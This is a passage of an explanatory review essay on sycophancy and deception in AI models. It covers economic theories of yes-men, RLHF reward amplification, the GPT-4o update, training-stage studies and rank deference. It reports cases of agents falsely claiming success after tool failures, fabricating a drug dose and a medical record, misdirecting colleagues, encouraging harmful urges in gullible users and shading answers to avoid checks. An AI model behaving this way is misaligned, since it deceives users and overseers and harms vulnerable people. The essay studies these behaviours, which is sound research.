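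Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped. The rate of deception fell from 63.8% to 25% in DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50% in Kimi and from 77.5% to 30% in GLM. Guo and colleagues describe the reductions as limited. They are large for a change of wording, but a hospital could not leave an agent unsupervised with patient records if it still hides between a quarter and half of its failures.

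### Concealment or error?

A false report could also be an honest mistake. An agent that gets an error message halfway through a long task might fail to account for it and carry on as if the step had worked. Guo and colleagues think such mistakes partly explain the false reports, because tool failures appeared only as short lines of text, with no penalty and no instructions about what to do next. They also think training contributes by favouring answers that look helpful and complete over answers that admit a gap.

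Error doesn't explain all of these cases. One agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner, logged "Dose found: None", and then reported a specific dose with a plausible justification. Writing a fake medical record and saving it under the requested file name is also hard to call an oversight. Deception dropped after a plain instruction, and an agent that had overlooked the failure could hardly have reported it when told to. In many cases, then, the agents could have disclosed the problem but by default did not.

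This doesn't establish that agents share the motives of an employee who hides a problem to protect their job. A model that has learned to fill every gap with plausible text would produce many of the same reports without representing the user as someone to mislead. A fixed answer format makes the motive harder to judge, because an agent that picks C without a source may be guessing only because the user allowed no answers except A to D. And if the requested document was real but the agent couldn't download it, the agent might have found the right information elsewhere on the web. Its answer would then be correct, and only its account of the source would be misleading.

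The results are even weaker evidence about power. Guo and colleagues call the deception "upward" because the user gives the orders, but every agent in the benchmark took orders from a user. With no comparison group, we can't tell whether the agents would have been more candid with an equal, or in a log that no one with authority would read. As with the MUM effect, the behaviour might not depend on rank.

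### True statements that mislead

Newer agents also give misleading accounts without being asked to, although the best evidence concerns what they tell people who aren't their users. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company's Slack workspace in which four employees left the staffing of a project to their personal AI agents. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had privately told colleagues that they wanted to avoid working with Bob because of repeated harassment, but one of them had to work with him. Their agents could read these messages but had been told not to reveal private matters, and another agent kept asking them for "the actual obstacle".

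An agent in this position could disclose the secret, refuse to explain, give in, or mislead the others. Taraz and colleagues distinguish two ways of misleading. A false claim contradicts the agent's own information, as when Alice's agent said she was well suited to the other assignment although her messages showed she was unprepared for it. Misdirection uses only true statements but presents a minor consideration as if it were the real reason. For instance, the agent might cite a genuine scheduling conflict that has nothing to do with why Alice wants the other assignment.

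Seven open-weight models supplied 140 agents for Alice and Carol, and 135 of them tried to avoid Bob. Of those 135, 107 (79%) made false claims or misdirected the others. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim but still concluded that it wasn't false. This makes concealment hard to distinguish from error, because these agents persuaded themselves of a convenient claim.

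These agents were protecting their own user's wishes and secrets from other people, as a loyal assistant might cover for the boss, rather than hiding bad news from a superior. The design put them under pressure to do this. Instructions strongly affected what they revealed. With no mention of confidentiality, about 71% disclosed the wish to avoid Bob. The standard instruction reduced this to 29% and a strict one to 1%.

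If agents treated their own users the same way, checking each sentence of a report for accuracy would catch false claims but miss misdirection. Taraz and colleagues could detect the misdirection because they had the private messages and could compare the reason an agent gave with what it had read. To make that comparison, a user who receives only the final report would also need the record of what the agent did and enough time to read it.

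## Why would a rational adviser agree with the person who judges it?

A user who can't compare an agent's report with the record may have to judge it by whether it fits what they already believed. Managers often judge their staff's reports the same way. In several economic theories, a self-interested adviser judged this way benefits from agreeing, even when the person in charge wants the truth and doesn't enjoy hearing their own views repeated.

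### Paying for effort without knowing the truth

The best-known of these theories is Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* describes its basic set-up. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for part of a design. An employee can investigate, and gets a more accurate estimate by working harder. The boss already has a rougher estimate and wants to encourage the employee to work hard.

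If the right number came out later, the boss could pay the employee for getting close to it. If nobody learns the right number, the boss has only their own estimate to compare the employee's with. Paying the employee for getting close to the boss's estimate still encourages effort, because careful estimates and the boss's estimate both tend to be near the right number. But it also gives the employee a reason to find out what the boss thinks. Comparing several employees' estimates has the same flaw, since each employee gains by learning what the others will say.

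The boss in this theory isn't vain. The pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to motivate the worker.

A made-up example, simpler than Prendergast's own model, shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose neither the boss nor the worker has any idea of the right number before looking into it. The worker estimates 10 from the evidence, with an error variance (average squared error) of 1. The boss's estimate has an error variance of 4. The worker doesn't see that estimate but hears a hint that it is about 16, and the hint adds error with a variance of 1.

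The boss pays more the closer the report is to the boss's estimate, so the worker tries to predict that estimate. The worker's own evidence predicts it with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, because both of them could be wrong about the right number. The hint predicts it with a variance of only 1. The best prediction weights each figure by one over its variance:

(10/5 + 16/1) / (1/5 + 1/1) = 15

As a guide to the right number, though, the hint is the weaker of the two. It has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, against 1 for the worker's evidence:

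(10/1 + 16/5) / (1/1 + 1/5) = 11

The boss's opinion is some evidence, so a worker who cared only about the truth would move from 10 to 11. The remaining move from 11 to 15 is sycophancy. A worker who heard no hint would report 10, because their own evidence would then be the best guide to both the truth and the boss's estimate.

If the boss could pay for closeness to the right number instead, the same worker would report 11, even though the boss would still control the worker's pay. So in this example, unequal power produces sycophancy only because the boss can't check the report against the right number.

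The worker's conformity leaves the boss with much worse information. By combining the worker's unaltered evidence with their own estimate, the boss could reach an error variance of 0.8. If the worker conforms, and the boss understands the worker's method but doesn't know exactly what the worker heard, the lowest error variance the boss can reach is about 3.5, hardly better than the 4 they would have with no worker. A boss who knew the exact hint could recover the worker's evidence from the report (6 × 15 − 5 × 16 = 10). Users of AI assistants can reread their own hints, but they don't know how much weight the assistant gave them.

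The hint also removes most of the reason to work hard. Suppose a careless worker's evidence has a variance of 4 rather than 1. The table gives the average squared distance between the report and the boss's estimate, which the worker wants to keep small.

| | Careful worker | Careless worker |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 5 | 8 |
| Hint | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Without a hint, care brings the report much closer to the boss's estimate. With one, it makes almost no difference.

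### Effort or honesty

Firms therefore face a trade-off, because strong incentives encourage workers both to investigate and to conform, while a flat salary removes both incentives. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. The desire to conform also tends to centralise decisions, presumably because a boss gains little by consulting people who repeat the boss's view.

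In *Favoritism in Organizations* (1993), Prendergast and Topel argue that firms respond to biased supervisors by tying pay less closely to performance and by allocating rewards through bureaucratic rules. Monitoring the supervisors directly is risky, partly because it can create yes men.

The trade-off may not be inevitable. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a suitably designed contract can get a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Conformity would then be a result of badly designed rewards. But many real rewards are much cruder than such a contract, including a thumbs-up or the verdict of a human rater who compares two answers without being able to check either.

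Overcoming Bias raises a different objection. A boss in the situation Prendergast describes should hide their opinion until the last possible moment, because revealing it early destroys the incentive to work. Yet real bosses who have yes men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses may be displaying dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by how well their staff agree with them. If so, many real yes men exist more because of status than because effort is hard to motivate. The objection is weaker for AI, since users who mention their opinion are seldom trying to make the assistant work harder.

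Other economists assume that the manager prefers people who agree. In Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (2016), a manager favours a worker with similar opinions, as managers did in Robin and colleagues' experiment. The worker's best response is to state an opinion between their own and the manager's. The worker also puts in less effort, but that result follows from an assumption that conforming makes effort harder. This theory is closer than Prendergast's to the approval account of AI sycophancy, because the manager rewards agreement for its own sake.

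### Protecting a reputation

An adviser may also distort advice to protect a reputation. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) mentions a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but isn't soft on communism. The analyst and the government want the same things. But if the analyst recommends better relations, the government may conclude that the analyst is soft on communism and discount the analyst's future advice. The analyst therefore has a reason to hide a sincere opinion to keep the government's trust.

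Being right doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50% chance that the analyst is unbiased, that an unbiased analyst's evidence is right 75% of the time, and that a biased analyst always recommends better relations. If an honest analyst makes that recommendation and events prove it correct, Morris's formula gives the government's new belief that the analyst is unbiased:

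(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

If the analyst recommends better relations and proves right, the analyst's reputation still falls from 50% to 43%, because a biased analyst would have said the same thing. If the recommendation proves wrong, it falls to 20%. Recommending against better relations would raise it to 100%. Morris shows that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the advice conveys no information. The government's suspicion can still be useful overall, since it discourages biased advisers from pushing their cause and helps to identify them.

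Morris's analyst avoids advice that would look biased, which isn't the same as agreeing with the listener. An assistant with this motive might give the same overcautious answer to a user who believes in fasting and one who thinks it's a fad. Its answers would differ only if it expected the two users to suspect it of different biases. The theory also assumes that the adviser can't prove what they know. An analyst who could show the government the evidence would have less to fear from telling the truth, and the same should apply to an assistant that can cite its sources.

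Agreement itself improves a source's reputation in Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). To take some invented numbers, suppose a reader is 80% sure that a rumour is true, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). An excellent paper would confirm the rumour with a probability of 80%. For a mediocre one, the probability is:

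0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The reader should raise the estimated chance that the newspaper is excellent from 50% to 59% if it confirms the rumour, and lower it to 31% if it denies the rumour. This reasoning is correct, but it gives a newspaper that wants to look excellent a reason to tell readers what they already believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that the resulting bias can leave everyone in the market worse off. They predict less bias when readers get independent evidence of the truth, much as Prendergast's problem would disappear if the boss eventually learned the right number.

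### Avoiding a check

Cheng and Reshidi apply this kind of reasoning to AI companies and reach a more surprising result. They compare three things: what the user expected, the AI model's honest best estimate, and the answer it gives. If the best estimate is a distance t from what the user expected, and the answer is a distance r(t) from it, the answer is sycophantic when

|r(t)| < |t|

and exaggerated when |r(t)| > |t|. Suppose a user expects a diet to take off 2 kg and the model's best estimate is 6 kg. An answer of 4 kg would be sycophantic and an answer of 8 kg would be exaggerated. The best estimate already gives the user's view its proper weight.

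In this theory, the user doesn't know whether the model is as reliable on their own question as the company advertises. The company wants the user to believe it is, and chooses a rule for turning the model's best estimates into answers. The company gains nothing from agreement itself, and the only power the theory requires users to have is the ability to leave.

If users never check a model's answers, its best strategy is to exaggerate. A reliable model relies more on its own evidence and less on what the user expected, so its answers differ more from that expectation. An honest but less reliable model stays closer to the expectation, which reveals that it is less reliable. It can look more reliable by exaggerating how much its answers differ from what the user expected.

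Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper instead shifts its reports toward its readers' beliefs, because those reports can take only two values. When the question is whether a rumour is true, a mediocre source contradicts a well-informed reader more often than an excellent source does, so agreement suggests quality. When the answer can be any number, quality is suggested by a bold report, one far from what the reader expected.

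Checking reduces the exaggeration but doesn't end it. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical illustration, a model as good as advertised would move 97% of the way from the user's expectation to what its evidence indicates, while the actual model should move only 30%. With no checks, the company in their formula stretches the distance between the user's expectation and the best estimate by 80%. The stretch falls to 19% if users check a quarter of answers at random, and to about 6% if they check every answer. Some exaggeration remains because the damage from a distortion exposed by a check grows with the square of the distortion, so a very small exaggeration does almost no damage but still makes the model look a little more reliable.

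The result changes if users check surprising answers more often. A check hurts the less reliable model even when it is honest, because its answers tend to be further from the truth than the advertised model's would be. The company therefore gains from answers close to what the user expected, because users check those less often.

Another invented example shows why a little sycophancy pays. Suppose the model's best estimate is 3 units from the user's expectation, and users would check an answer that far away 40% of the time. Moving the answer to 2.9 units lowers the chance of a check to 39%. When the advertised model is nearly perfect, the damage from a check is proportional to the variance of the actual model's error, say 1, plus the square of the distortion. Honesty costs

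0.40 × 1 = 0.400

and the slightly sycophantic answer costs

0.39 × (1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.394

In Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, the chance of a check is zero for an answer the user fully expected and rises towards a quarter for very surprising ones. The company's best rule is then sycophantic for about 85% of the model's best estimates. It exaggerates the rest, which are already so far from the user's expectation that moving the answer further away hardly affects the chance of a check.

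The theory predicts that sycophancy will become more common as companies advertise greater reliability, if the model's actual reliability on the user's topic stays the same. It predicts less sycophancy when the model is nearly as reliable as advertised or far less reliable. A very unreliable model's honest answers would stay so close to what the user already expects that the model would have to exaggerate to hide its unreliability.

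In this theory, no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy. If users checked every answer equally often, they would get exaggerated answers. Ending the reward for agreement in training would not be enough either, because the incentive to avoid checks would remain.

### How well AI companies fit the theory

Cheng and Reshidi assume that the company commits itself to a rule before any question arrives. This fits AI companies well, because they can't consider each query separately but can train a model to answer in a certain way. The model doesn't have to calculate anything during a conversation. This theory, like the approval account, is therefore compatible with Shapira and colleagues' finding that it made little difference whether the user would see the answer.

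The theory also assumes that users know the rule and use it to interpret each answer correctly. This is much less plausible, since companies don't publish how much their models slant their answers, and may not know. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, make the weaker assumption that users don't know exactly how sycophantic an assistant is but may be right about the average. Users who are right about the average discount the advice properly, so sycophancy doesn't distort their choices on average. Naive users, who expect too little sycophancy, mistake some of the agreement for evidence. If most real users are naive, a company could mislead them more easily than Cheng and Reshidi suppose, and its best rule might be different.

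A company also probably doesn't know how reliable its model is on every topic. The same assistant answers questions about law, medicine and car repair, and its developer has good measurements of its reliability on only some of them. Training might still produce the predicted pattern without anyone planning it, for instance by rewarding answers that keep users from leaving, but Cheng and Reshidi don't model the training process.

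The theory's account of sycophancy depends entirely on users checking surprising answers more often, which Cheng and Reshidi assume. In their setting, someone who only wants an accurate estimate should check surprising answers less often, because those answers are more likely to come from a reliable model. Checking them more often makes sense if the stakes rise quickly enough with how surprising the answer is. An employee might be in this position if their boss blames them only for errors that led them to depart from the usual practice.

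Cheng and Reshidi ran no experiments, but they cite evidence that sycophancy varies by topic, as their theory predicts. In one study they cite, models adopted a user's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. The evidence account predicts the same difference if the models are less sure of the law. A better test would train two copies of one model, each on feedback from a different group of people. The first group would check all answers equally often, and the second would mostly check surprising ones. Both groups would have to rate answers only on how reliable they seemed. Cheng and Reshidi's theory predicts that the first copy will exaggerate and the second will be sycophantic. The approval account gives no reason to expect either copy to exaggerate.

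## How does training turn approval into agreement?

Raters who compare two AI answers often can't check either one, much like the boss in Prendergast's model. If they tend to prefer agreeable answers, a reward model can learn that preference, and training the assistant with that reward model can then make it more agreeable. The approval account depends on all of these steps.

### What raters prefer

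In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that raters favour agreement. They had GPT-4 label how the answers differed on 23 features in each of 15,000 pairs that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people had chosen. The effect was modest, though. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

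Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 misconceptions, comparing a persuasive answer that endorsed each misconception with one that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time, but this may be partly because the endorsement was a fuller answer. It usually scored corrections higher when they explained the mistake, but still favored the endorsement 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters weren't the users who held the beliefs, so the endorsements didn't flatter them. They probably chose wrong answers because the answers were convincing and the researchers didn't let them look anything up.

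Sometimes the user is right, so a rater who rewards agreement may be rewarding a correct answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three sets of human comparisons. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
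|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters had a weak overall preference for agreement, and much of it was for agreement with users who were right. The clearest exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly favoured answers that supported a user's mistaken view of a moral or personal matter. Rewarding agreement with users who are right could still make a model sycophantic, because it might learn that agreement in general earns reward.

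Some ratings come from AI models that follow written grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for them. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained under these instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. Values picked at random moved the rate in either direction. The effect is small, but it shows that training can reward agreement even if nobody involved wants to be agreed with.

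### How a small preference grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), a different team from the one that tested the evidence account, work out when training turns such preferences into behaviour. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

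Suppose raters compare an answer that endorses a user's false belief with one that corrects it, and they choose the endorsement 62% of the time. To match their choices, the reward model must give the endorsement a reward about 0.5 higher, since ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49.

Preference training usually includes a restraint that keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result of training is:

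new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

The base probability is how often the model gave an answer before this training, and β is the strength of the restraint. Suppose the model endorsed the false belief 40% of the time and β is 0.5. A reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of endorsing it by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.72:

(0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6) ≈ 0.64

The model now endorses the false belief about 64% of the time. With a weaker restraint (β = 0.25), the figure would be 83%. This calculation does not include the user's rank.

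The same reward advantage has little effect on a model that was already sure of the truth. If the model endorsed the belief 2% of the time before training, it would endorse it about 5% of the time afterwards. The approval account therefore also predicts more sycophancy where a model is unsure, so that pattern doesn't by itself favour the evidence account.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that training increases sycophancy exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, those that endorse the user's false belief have a higher average exp(reward/β) than those that don't. A smaller β means stronger training. When training is light, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but when it is strong, a few very high-scoring endorsements can be enough to raise sycophancy. For example, suppose 40% of answers are endorsements and the rest are corrections. Every correction scores 1, while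 90% of endorsements score 0 and the most charming 10% score 3. Endorsements score less on average, so light training (β = 5) reduces their share of answers from 40% to 37%, but strong training (β = 0.5) raises it from 40% to 79%.

Even when raters prefer endorsements in most comparisons, endorsements may not get the higher average reward, because a few one-sided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose raters prefer an endorsement to each of four ordinary corrections 70% of the time, but to a fifth, exceptionally clear correction only 2% of the time. They choose the endorsement in 56% of comparisons overall, yet the corrections get a slightly higher average reward.

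The researchers tested how often public reward models score endorsements above corrections. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's answer, then generated 64 endorsements and 64 corrections for each question and scored them. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. When the researchers generated several answers from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the remaining majority.

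### A penalty for agreement

A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

penalty = β × ln(E/C)

Here E is the average of exp(reward/β) among endorsements and C is the same average among corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the example above, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5, which cancels the reward advantage, so the model again endorses the belief 40% of the time. This penalty changes the results of ordinary preference training less than any other way of preventing the increase, but it doesn't reduce the original 40%.

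The researchers derived this penalty but didn't train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that using the new reward to pick the best of several answers reduced sycophancy. To use the penalty in training, a developer would need to know which of the users' beliefs in the training data are false and have a reliable way to detect agreement with them. Users often only hint at what they believe, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

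### The GPT-4o update

Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement sounds supportive, or because the raters share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. The thumbs-up ratings used to train the April 2025 update to GPT-4o came from users rating answers to their own questions.

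According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. Besides the ratings, it had altered how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

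OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began withdrawing the update, which took about a day.

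The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, which the added ratings also rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each launch and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when users' ratings are good.

The case fits the approval account, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report comparing versions trained with and without the thumbs-up signal. It also said that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect in 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while someone else's profile made little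 difference. Information about a user can therefore increase a model's agreement during a conversation without further training or more power for the user.

### Learning which users to please

A model trained on paid raters' judgments usually has no information about the person judging a given answer, so it can only learn what pleases raters in general. A model trained on users' ratings can learn to treat different users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeatedly training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

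In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but some, whom the researchers had described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, preferred encouragement. Even when only 2% of users preferred encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard sycophancy tests did not distinguish this model from the original.

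These simulated users all had the same power over the model, since each could give one rating, but the model treated them differently depending on how it could win their approval. Human flatterers also favour receptive targets, but an employee usually has to consider how much the target can do for them too. Training on user ratings could therefore produce selective flattery even among users with equal power.

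In another setting, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot reported it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. Such training could produce the false reports of success that Guo and colleagues found in AI agents.

Williams and colleagues found this behaviour hard to remove. When they used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but started talking users out of their trips. Mixing in conversations from standard safety training improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity but did little to reduce the harm, even when those conversations made up 75% of the data.

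The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real users would do so. Even if few would, the 2% result suggests they may be enough to teach a model that behaviour.

### Agreement before preference training

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, which is evidence against the idea that preference training creates sycophancy. Reinforcement learning did make some forms of sycophancy more common, such as repeating a user's mistakes. But repeating mistakes became less common when they used the reward model from that training to pick the best of several answers from an older model.

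Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three model families whose developers had published copies saved after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterward. On a test of personal advice, for example, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% before training on example answers, 74.5% after it and 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

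OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers. This was one of the largest increases late in training, and approval doesn't explain it because that stage doesn't depend on approval.

Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether models are sycophantic before they become assistants. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that those studies measured two different behaviours. The first is deference to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". All the base models tested in the paper, which had learned only to predict text, already did this, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Preference training can't have created that habit, but either the imitation account or the evidence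 account could explain it.

The second behaviour is abandoning an answer when the user objects. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers no evidence. The base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Every later checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, including checkpoints from before preference training. In Tülu 3, the rate was highest after training on example answers and fell after preference training, whereas in OLMo 2 it rose at each stage.

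When the user's reply named a different answer, the later checkpoints switched to it in 61–100% of cases. Several gave up confident answers almost as readily as doubtful ones. The evidence account explains this poorly, because under Bayes' rule a confident model should be less likely to switch. Perhaps models learn from the example answers that a good assistant accepts correction. They could learn that role even if the user had no power over them.

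Studies disagree about whether base models give way to users. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models and found that most already gave way before they were trained as assistants. The method may explain part of the disagreement, since Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, and a model may be more likely to abandon an answer it didn't produce. General training can also include instruction-style data, which blurs the boundary between it and assistant training. In OLMo 3, a user's contrary opinion raised the chance of a changed answer by 24 percentage points before the developers added such data, and by 59 points soon afterwards.

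Preference training may matter more than Yang and colleagues suggest. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerges during this stage. Yang and colleagues also saw OLMo 3's scores rise on all three tests during preference training, but only by 2 to 4 points. According to Blank and colleagues, the sycophancy came from another model, the "teacher", through neutral training data. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. Preference training can therefore increase agreement even when nobody has rewarded an agreeable answer.

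Approval may also affect models indirectly. AI models wrote many of the example answers used to train the model families that Yang and colleagues studied, and those older models had already been through preference training. Sycophancy that appears before a model's own preference training could have come from an older model's raters. Developers of the older models haven't published enough detail to check this.

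Later training also affects which questions a model gives way on. Huang and Cai used a story whose narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asked models whether this was wrong. When the user expressed a contrary opinion, the chance that Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's assistant, built on the same base model, it rose only from 49% to 60%. Of the questions on which Tülu 3 70B gave way most after preference training, 90% were also among those on which the released version gave way most, compared with 50% for a different assistant built on the same base. A developer therefore can't rely on tests of one assistant to find another's weak points.

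## Do models agree more with people of higher rank or expertise?

Of the three explanations for sycophancy, only the imitation account predicts that models will agree more with people simply because they rank higher. Researchers test this by keeping a claim the same and changing who appears to make it.

In some experiments an impressive title leads models to make many more errors, and in others it makes almost no difference. These results are hard to interpret because most titles indicate both rank and knowledge. A model that sides with a professor against a student may be deferring to the professor's rank, or it may just be treating the professor as the better source, as the evidence account predicts.

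### Characters of different rank

The broadest test of rank is the role-playing experiment by Vijjini and colleagues. They chose 14 pairs of roles, such as bishop and priest or head chef and sous chef, and gave the roles short character descriptions from an existing collection. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs they checked. Two copies of the same model then played the characters in conversations of up to 15 turns.

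In the persuasion test, the researchers took the opening of a real argument, such as one about whether space exploration is worth the money, and had the two characters continue it. They used only 11 of the 14 pairs because the collection of arguments had no suitable topics for the other three. In a separate test, one character asked the other for something a model should refuse, which could be as mild as a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged the outcomes and agreed with human judges on about 80% of a sample.

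| Model | Persuaded by a lower-ranking character | Persuaded by a higher-ranking character | Met an unsafe request from a lower-ranking character | Met an unsafe request from a higher-ranking character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
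| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Higher rank gave a small advantage in every comparison. For GPT-5, it changed the outcome of about one argument in 40. The advantage shrank slightly after the first few turns.

Vijjini and colleagues also report that rank matters less in larger models. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the persuasion gap fell from 4.7 percentage points in the 7-billion-weight model to 1.8 in the 72-billion-weight model. The evidence from the Llama family is less clear, because the gap for Llama 3.1 70B is only 1.6 points in the main results, but the figures in the appendix imply a gap of more than 5 points at every stage of the conversation.

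The researchers also looked for subtler signs of rank in the characters' language. In four of the six models, higher-ranking characters said "we" more and "I" less, as people in authority tend to do. People of lower rank tend to match the other person's style, for example by using pronouns and articles at a similar rate. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reported that lower-ranking characters did this more, but the differences in the paper were small and not statistically significant.

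Vijjini told Science News that models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". Comparing training stages gives this imitation account some support. Preference training barely changed the persuasion gap, which went from 3.4 to 3.8 points in Mistral 7B and from 2.7 to 2.9 in OLMo 32B, so raters' approval probably didn't create it. However, both models had already learned from example answers before preference training, so the gap may have come from those examples rather than from ordinary text.

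When the researchers defined authority bias and asked GPT-5 to show none, the gap nearly disappeared, but the model also became almost impossible to persuade. Higher-ranking characters persuaded it 1.8% of the time and lower-ranking ones 1.6%. If it had ignored rank but still responded to arguments, the rate should have stayed near its usual 16%. The same instruction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's gap only from 6.1 to 4.9 points.

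These models may not have been deferring. A model that plays a teacher may give way to the principal because that makes a believable scene. The same model also wrote the principal's lines, and swapping the ranks changed both the speaker and the listener. The effect might therefore come from higher-ranking characters arguing more forcefully rather than from their listeners being more pliable.

### Senior and junior copies of a model

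In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano each rate how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. The copies were then shown each other's credentials and ratings, with no chance to argue, and could revise their own ratings. When one copy was labelled a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of about 500 trials and the senior in 24%. With equal credentials, the figures were 44% and 43%. The labels made the senior copy less likely to move by about as much as they made the junior copy more likely to.

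Barkett then paired GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and less capable model.

| Ranks in the mixed pair | GPT-4.1 nano moved | GPT-3.5 Turbo moved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

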